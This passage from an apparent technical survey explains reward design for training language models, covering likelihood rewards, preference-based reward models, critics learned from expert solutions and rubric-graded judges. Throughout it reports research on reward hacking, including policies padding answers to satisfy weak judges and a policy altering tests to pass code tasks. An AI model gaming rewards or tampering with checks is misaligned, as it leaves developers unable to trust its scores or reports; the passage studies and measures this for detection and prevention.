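The log-probability reward beat the right-or-wrong reward on general questions and matched it on mathematics and science. Token credit destabilised training until Piao and Park limited its size and kept it from reversing the direction of an update. More than half of the final gain on mathematics and science came from one small competition benchmark, where the score rose from 20% to 30%. Piao and Park warn that a token may fit the answer because it gives the answer away or matches its format, without contributing to the solution.

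### Rewarding the probability of the policy's own text

Most of the rewards above rise with the probability of a stored answer, which the policy can't change. If a reward rises with the probability of the policy's own response, the policy can get a higher reward by writing more predictable text. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues demonstrated this on requests with conditions that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. A response can meet such a condition without answering the request. In one of their examples, a model that could answer a question well without the condition listed the numbers from 0 to 4 when the condition was added.

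Yoon and colleagues wanted to keep the responses relevant. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response *y* to a request *x* with a condition *c* satisfies

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The program replaces the first factor but does not measure the second, which is how natural the response would be if the request had no condition. The reward therefore included a bonus that grew with the average log probability of the response's tokens, given the request without the condition. A frozen copy of the starting model computed these probabilities.

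With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this bonus produced long, repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The average log probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68 and the average response length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. A language model's rating of response quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. Training with the program alone had made responses too short, at 152 tokens, with a rating of 2.16.

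Their remedy, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model answers each request twice, once with the condition and once without it. The log probabilities of these two answers, given the request alone, set the lower and upper limits. A response inside the range gets a fixed bonus if it meets at least one of its conditions. A response above the upper limit gets no reward, even if it meets all of its conditions. With the same small model, the rating stayed at 4.01 and the average length at 550 tokens.

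Across five model configurations, the share of requests whose conditions the models met rose from 27.0% to 34.6% with CALIF, and the average rating rose from 4.51 to 4.59. With the program alone, the share rose to 44.9% but the rating fell to 2.96. Yoon and colleagues therefore preserved response quality but gave up more than half of the improvement in meeting the conditions.

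## Learning a score from comparisons and from expert solutions

A likelihood reward increases as the policy makes one stored answer more probable. A more general approach is to learn a function that can score any answer. The training data contains no scores, only people's choices between pairs of answers or solutions written by experts. Researchers look for scores that would explain this data, then train the policy on those scores.

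### From choices to numbers

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices between two answers into numbers by assuming that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, they will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Gaps add up, so if people prefer A to B and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a cycle, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

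To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each pair in which a labeller chose *y*<sub>w</sub> over *y*<sub>l</sub>, training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the current gap between two answers' scores is 1. Each labeller who prefers the higher-scored answer contributes a gradient of 0.27 towards widening the gap, and each who prefers the other contributes 0.73 towards narrowing it. These contributions cancel when 73% of labellers prefer the higher-scored answer, so training recovers the size of the gap from how often people disagree. If everyone agrees, no finite gap minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not how much better they think it is.

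The loss also leaves one constant per question undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question changes no prediction, because labellers only compare answers to the same question. An answer that scores 4 on one question may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the average score for each question, but a single pass mark for all questions would be meaningless.

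### Why reasoning is hard to compare

Most people can tell within seconds which of two replies is more polite, but to compare two long proofs, a labeller has to follow both and find the flaw in one. Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning gets longer, and that on tasks near the limits of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

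Suppose labellers pick the more polite reply 90% of the time, but pick a sound proof over a subtly flawed one only 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward gaps are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for politeness and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for soundness. The reward model therefore gives politeness more than five times the weight of soundness, although no labeller considers politeness that much more important. The small gap for soundness also lowers the variance of the rewards, which slows training.

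More labels can average out random disagreement, though it takes about 100 to distinguish a 60% preference from a coin flip by two standard errors. But if a confident tone persuades 60% of labellers to prefer the flawed proof, the gap becomes −0.41, and more labels only reinforce the reward model's incorrect ranking.

Uesato and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about mistakes even in school mathematics, and experts can be fooled in their own field. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) showed people with a biomedical PhD, or working towards one, the title of a US research grant and two abstracts, one real and one written by a model. The experts mistook the model's abstract for the real one 21% to 37% of the time when it came from one of three leading commercial models. When it came from a model trained specifically to imitate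 such abstracts, they were fooled 55% of the time (plus or minus nine points), no better than guessing. Five language models acting as judges were fooled only 35% of the time on average.

The experts were judging authenticity, not quality, but the result is still worrying for anyone who relies on human comparisons. The trained model was given only the title, so it must have invented the preliminary findings that its later abstracts cited in support of their hypotheses.

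### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long training against a reward model keeps improving true quality. Repeatedly asking people would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

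The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})},$$

where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The whole gain is gone at *d* = e<sup>α/β</sup>, which corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times that of the peak.

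Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimizing against the proxy, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Choosing the best of *n* samples by proxy score produced both the gains and the losses at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning did.

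Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. When data is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* and improves performance by only about 41%.

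On reasoning tasks, the decline can begin almost immediately. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning raised its proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more authoritative as they got worse. Human labellers would find such errors hard to catch.

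Reward models for individual steps have a mixed record too. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used several of them to train a policy that initially averaged 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with a conventional supervised step-reward model lowered that average, and only the paper's own method clearly beat ordinary GRPO.

A bigger reward model can be harder to exploit. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated their search for score-inflating strings on a 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model, the strings they found raised the average score on unseen problems by only 0.07, far less than with the small version. But their Qwen results showed that a reward model that resists such strings can still fail in training.

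### Inferring a reward from expert solutions

Many fields have plenty of good solutions but few labelled comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour would be close to optimal.

Inferring a reward from expert solutions is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert solves an equation by factorising and writes *x* = 3. A reward for right answers would explain this, but so would a reward for factorising or for ending with a whole number. A reward that gives every answer the same score would also explain it, since any behaviour is then optimal.

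A probabilistic assumption narrows the choice. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, model expert answers as samples from the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives answer *a* to question *q* a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*|*q*)e<sup>*r*(*a*,*q*)/β</sup>. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(a,q)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid q)}+c(q),$$

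where π<sub>E</sub> is the expert's distribution over answers. If researchers knew how often the expert would give every possible answer, and chose a value for β, only a constant per question would remain undetermined, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In practice they usually have one solution per question. The scores of all other answers then depend on how the reward network generalises.

To fit a reward with parameters φ, Cai and colleagues maximise the log probability of the expert answers. Differentiating it gives

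$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal L=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

The second term comes from the normalising constant. Each update raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the policy's own answers. The policy then trains on the new scores, and the two steps alternate.

In the adversarial form of this method, the reward comes from a critic trained to distinguish expert answers from the policy's. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, the best possible critic gives an answer the score π<sub>E</sub>/(π<sub>E</sub> + π), where π<sub>E</sub> and π are the answer's probabilities under the experts and the policy. An answer that is three times as common from experts as from the policy scores 0.75. Once the policy matches the experts, every answer scores 0.5 and the policy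 has nothing more to learn from the critic. This critic is different from the one in PPO, which predicts rewards.

### RARO

A critic that judges answers one at a time gives noisier rewards as the policy approaches the expert's level, because it increasingly has to guess whether an answer is the expert's. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic reasons about both, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, the policy gets 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward for a tie. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it does best to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. One language model plays both roles.

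The researchers tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In DeepMath, it solves general mathematics problems. In the third task, it writes poems, which GPT-5 compares with poems by experts.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
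| Imitating the expert answers | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Imitating answers with added explanations | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Answer checker | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every other method tested that didn't use a checker. On Countdown, it came close to training with a checker, and its policy learned to try combinations, reject them and backtrack. Giving it more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3%, while the model trained to imitate the expert stayed at 40.7%. On DeepMath, RARO remained about nine points behind training with a checker at both model sizes shown. When a problem has only one right answer, a critic that sees the expert's answer can judge many solutions by checking whether their answers match it. The poetry result is therefore better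 evidence that the method works without a checkable answer, although it depends on GPT-5's judgments of the poems.

RARO needs several safeguards. When the critic did not keep training on stored past answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.4%, no better than imitation. Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy to 35.9%, and removing the tie option lowered it to 38.6%. RARO also needed more training steps than training with a checker, and its rewards oscillated on poetry.

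### Learning to score the steps

If the experts' reasoning is available as well as their answers, a critic can learn to score parts of it. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic that gives each token a probability *D* of belonging to good reasoning. The token's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*). They compared versions that score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last token.

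| Training | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert reasoning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| Learned reward, last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| Learned reward, every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| Learned reward, every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Answer checker | 89.0% | 83.3% | 53.5% | 48.4% |

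The best learned reward beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset but never matched the checker. Scoring more tokens usually made training worse, because the critic's mistakes on individual tokens added noise. The experiment doesn't show whether learned step scores can assign credit within a solution, since the method averages the scores and gives every token in a sample the same advantage.

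The scores were more useful for finding errors. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution, the sharpest drop in the Llama critic's token scores fell within seven tokens of the change 81% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance.

Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no external verifier, but it relies on comparing final answers. The critic's positive examples include policy samples that reach the expert's answer, and its negative examples include samples that don't, along with deliberately corrupted expert reasoning. A critic trained only to separate expert text from policy text learned to recognise style, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31% with this critic rather than 56%. This comparison of answers isn't possible for prose proofs or advice, which have no final answers.

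### When a learned reward beats imitation

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised training on expert text is a special case of an inverse reinforcement-learning method, so the trained model contains an implicit reward for each token. They extracted these rewards and used them for further reinforcement learning, and the resulting models outperformed the ones trained only by imitation on instruction-following tests. A separate critic is therefore worth training only if it improves on these implicit rewards.

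Learning a score from expert solutions is most useful when experts' answers are available without the reasoning behind them. Bou and colleagues trained a judge to estimate the probability that a single answer came from the reference set, and used that probability as the policy's only reward. The judge never saw the policy's reasoning. They tested the method on multiplying four-digit numbers, on Countdown-Code (a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program), and on working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

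| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Exact checker | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Smaller judge | 86.1% (0.6B) | 71.8% (1.7B) | 77.3% (8B) |
| Larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

Imitation failed almost completely at multiplication, where a model has to work out intermediate results that the reference answers don't contain. It easily did best on molecular formulas, probably because the model could learn to write them without explicit reasoning. The larger judges matched or beat the checker, although those runs were longer. On molecular formulas, one likely reason is that the judge could still rank the samples when the checker rejected all of them.

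Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Right in the Right Way* that a critic alone was not enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs, using 22,000 fixes written by people. With only a critic's reward, the model learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy did not improve. Correctness, unlike the size of an edit, is only implicit in the text. Their critic also brought little improvement on Countdown-Code, where Bou and colleagues succeeded. Their critics were the same size as the policy, while Bou and colleagues used judges of up to 32 billion parameters and trained for up to 4,000 steps. These differences probably explain much of the gap in results, though the starting models and demonstrations also differed.

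A learned reward helps when the critic can recognise good work that the policy can't yet produce. Otherwise the critic tends to learn whatever most easily separates the expert texts from the policy's. In Damani and colleagues' experiments with stories, a critic that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving the critic summaries instead made training more stable.

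Continuing to train the critic gives some protection against over-optimisation. When Bou and colleagues used a fixed language model to judge invented research abstracts, 125 of the policy's last 128 were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a critic that was still being trained, the abstracts stayed varied and moved into biomedicine, the field of the reference abstracts, although the prompt never mentioned that field.

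A critic trained to recognise expert solutions gives a lower score to any answer it can distinguish from them, even a better one. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem, because a person can prefer an answer that no one in the data could have written.

Where a checker exists, Damani and colleagues multiply its result by the critic's score, so an answer has to be both correct and similar to an expert's. On program repair, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small. On Countdown-Code, the model could also pass by altering the test. After imitation and then training with the checker alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the combined reward, it cheated 1% of the time, apparently because once cheating became common, the critic learned to recognise it as a sign that the policy had written the answer. About 10% of the demonstrations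 also contained cheating, and the combined reward would presumably be less effective at preventing it if many more of them did.

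## Grading by written criteria with a model as judge

A rubric states in writing what makes an answer good, as a list of weighted criteria for one question, whereas a critic trained on expert answers has to infer this. A judge model reads each of the policy's answers and marks every criterion as met or not, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. The method doesn't require questions to have checkable answers, so developers can use it for medical advice, scientific explanations and proofs in prose.

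### From marks to a number

Most criteria describe something a good answer contains and have a positive weight. Others describe a fault and have a negative one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|},$$

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise.

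Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and a fault with weight −4. The absolute weights add up to 14. An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 points, for a reward of 11/14, or about 0.79. Committing the fault lowers the reward to 7/14, or 0.50. An empty answer also avoids the fault, so its reward is 4/14, or about 0.29.

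The judge can also combine the criteria into a score itself. It reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

With a weighted sum, several minor merits can outweigh a serious error. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. When they computed weighted sums, they gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a listed fault 0.9.

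With these weights, an answer that works through the formula carefully and recommends the full 780 units without a warning would score 0.51. A short answer that recommends 150 units and explains the risk, but leaves out the calculation, would score 0.49.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Expert rubrics are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models write criteria from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training with a judge that used no rubric. GPQA-Diamond is the more independent test because it is multiple-choice, whereas GPT-4o-mini, the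 judge in training, also graded the HealthBench answers.

A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
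| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Showing the answer to the judge without any rubric helped about as much as a rubric written without the answer, and turning the answer into criteria added another four points. The details of the rubric mattered less. In a related test, removing the fault criteria left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the fault criteria didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. A single list of generic criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

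A rubric can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, revises the criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers.

Rubrics can also supplement a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps a final-answer check would accept.

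### Judges that credit unmet criteria

A rubric reward can rise even when the answers do not improve, either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these two failures separately.

To study the judge, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, mostly by giving credit that the panel refused. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% in both fields.

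Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They measured what share of this new credit was wrong:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous measurement, and *U* is 1 if all three panel members reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, *E* rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, *E* stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable medical policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini.

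HealthBench scores confirmed the difference. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

The panel makes mistakes too. Human experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the panel members did, so some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts only slightly less. A modest difference in accuracy before training therefore led to a large difference during training.

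Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause.

| What the judge did | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a reason, but the answer gives only the dose |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a treatment, and the judge assumes it has ruled out the alternative |
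| Accepted something related or too general | 29.4% | The criterion names a specific drug interaction, but the answer only mentions interactions |

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training, but the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Training seems to have made the judges' existing mistakes more common.

A panel of frontier models is too expensive for routine monitoring, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write several answers to each question. They then calculate

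$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big],$$

where the two terms are the average log probability per token that the policy gives those answers without the rubric and with it. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In each of the four main runs, it correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through training, while the judge's reward gave no reason to stop.

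Some judges approve answers that are empty or contain only stock phrases, and Gupta and Joshi describe training runs in which policies ended up writing little else. Judges that reason before grading don't necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found, according to Gupta and Joshi, that policies trained with such judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

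### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it graded without them. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

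A possible reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500, criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or that prohibit something carried only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the presence criteria to meeting 42.5%, but its success rate on the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

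A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing the policy might add. In the example with weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4, a new paragraph that meets the second criterion raises the reward by 3/14, or about 0.21. A false claim in the same paragraph lowers the reward only if it is the fault listed in the rubric.

Using a stronger judge reduced the fall in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

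The judges grading without a rubric had instructions to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors, which may have exaggerated the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they showed only a correlation between the rubrics' content and the decline. According to Gupta and Joshi, in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2026) incomplete rubrics did much less harm than reversed ones, which cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9.

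### Changing the criteria at every step

Many rubrics contain a generic criterion such as "well-organized", and if the rubric is fixed, a policy can earn credit for it on every question by opening with a tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. In the example above, removing the first criterion changes the answer's score from 11/14 to 6/9, or 0.67, and removing the second instead changes it to 11/11. All samples for the same question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

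On average, dropout doesn't change which samples training favours. It adds noise, which is largest for samples whose advantage depends on a single criterion. This may stop the policy from relying on any one shortcut, although Yang and colleagues present that only as an intuition.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on separate benchmarks scored by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score under Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score under GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. This is the same over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with learned reward models. The table shows scores under Claude, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

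| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points with it. Peak scores were similar either way, so a developer who checks progress with a stronger judge and stops at the peak could get much of the same benefit without dropout. Both judges graded against the benchmarks' rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout helps with faults that no criterion mentions.

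Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and dropout removes each with 50% probability, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which further improved the scores under Claude.

### Checking some criteria with a program

A program can often check part of an answer even when it can't check the whole. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such partial checks in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* to train models to answer questions about images. For each checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value, such as a time or an object's position, from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. A judge grades the remaining criteria.

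The extractor doesn't see the target, because it might copy the target instead of finding the value in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image, because if they did, either might solve the problem itself and credit the policy with the solution. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues graded 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary answers and false-positive rates for two groups of bad answers.

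| Grading method | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit when no final answer is given | Wrong credit for answers designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Targets and images visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Testing only ordinary answers would have shown no benefit from the program. Even the full method wrongly credited 18% of the adversarial answers, so a policy could still exploit it.

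The method also stops minor merits from compensating for a serious failure. If an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. The answer that recommended 780 units of bicarbonate would get zero under this rule, but so would the short answer with the safe dose, because that rubric marks the formula as essential. The rule is useful only if an acceptable answer must meet every criterion marked essential.

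Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and measured its average score on 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5%. Training with a final-answer check raised this to 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4%, and training with rubrics raised it to 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2%. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which probably makes their scores somewhat too high. The training questions had known answers, so the results support adding rubrics to an answer checker more than replacing the checker with them.

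### A testbed with known biases

It is usually hard to tell when reward hacking began, because the true quality of the answers is unknown and a judge may have many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that avoids both difficulties by adding one known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

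$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b.$$

A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased reward while tracking the clean one.

They tried each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of requests with specific instructions. The policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

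| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy generally found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with those answers. Most shortcuts rose in frequency by at least 40% within 100 steps once the policy discovered them. The format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time even when asked to. The two biases that the policy never exploited may have needed longer training.

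Hacking also harmed the model's real abilities. Training with the clean reward raised its HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%.

Wang and colleagues then built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. The agent is given the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the added bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about a shortcut, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut became established. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70, and two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed the hacking in three of the runs.

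The policy had learned to exploit a bias in all six runs, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias, and the shortcuts were visible on the surface of the text. A gradual increase in false medical claims would probably be harder to detect.

### Proofs in prose

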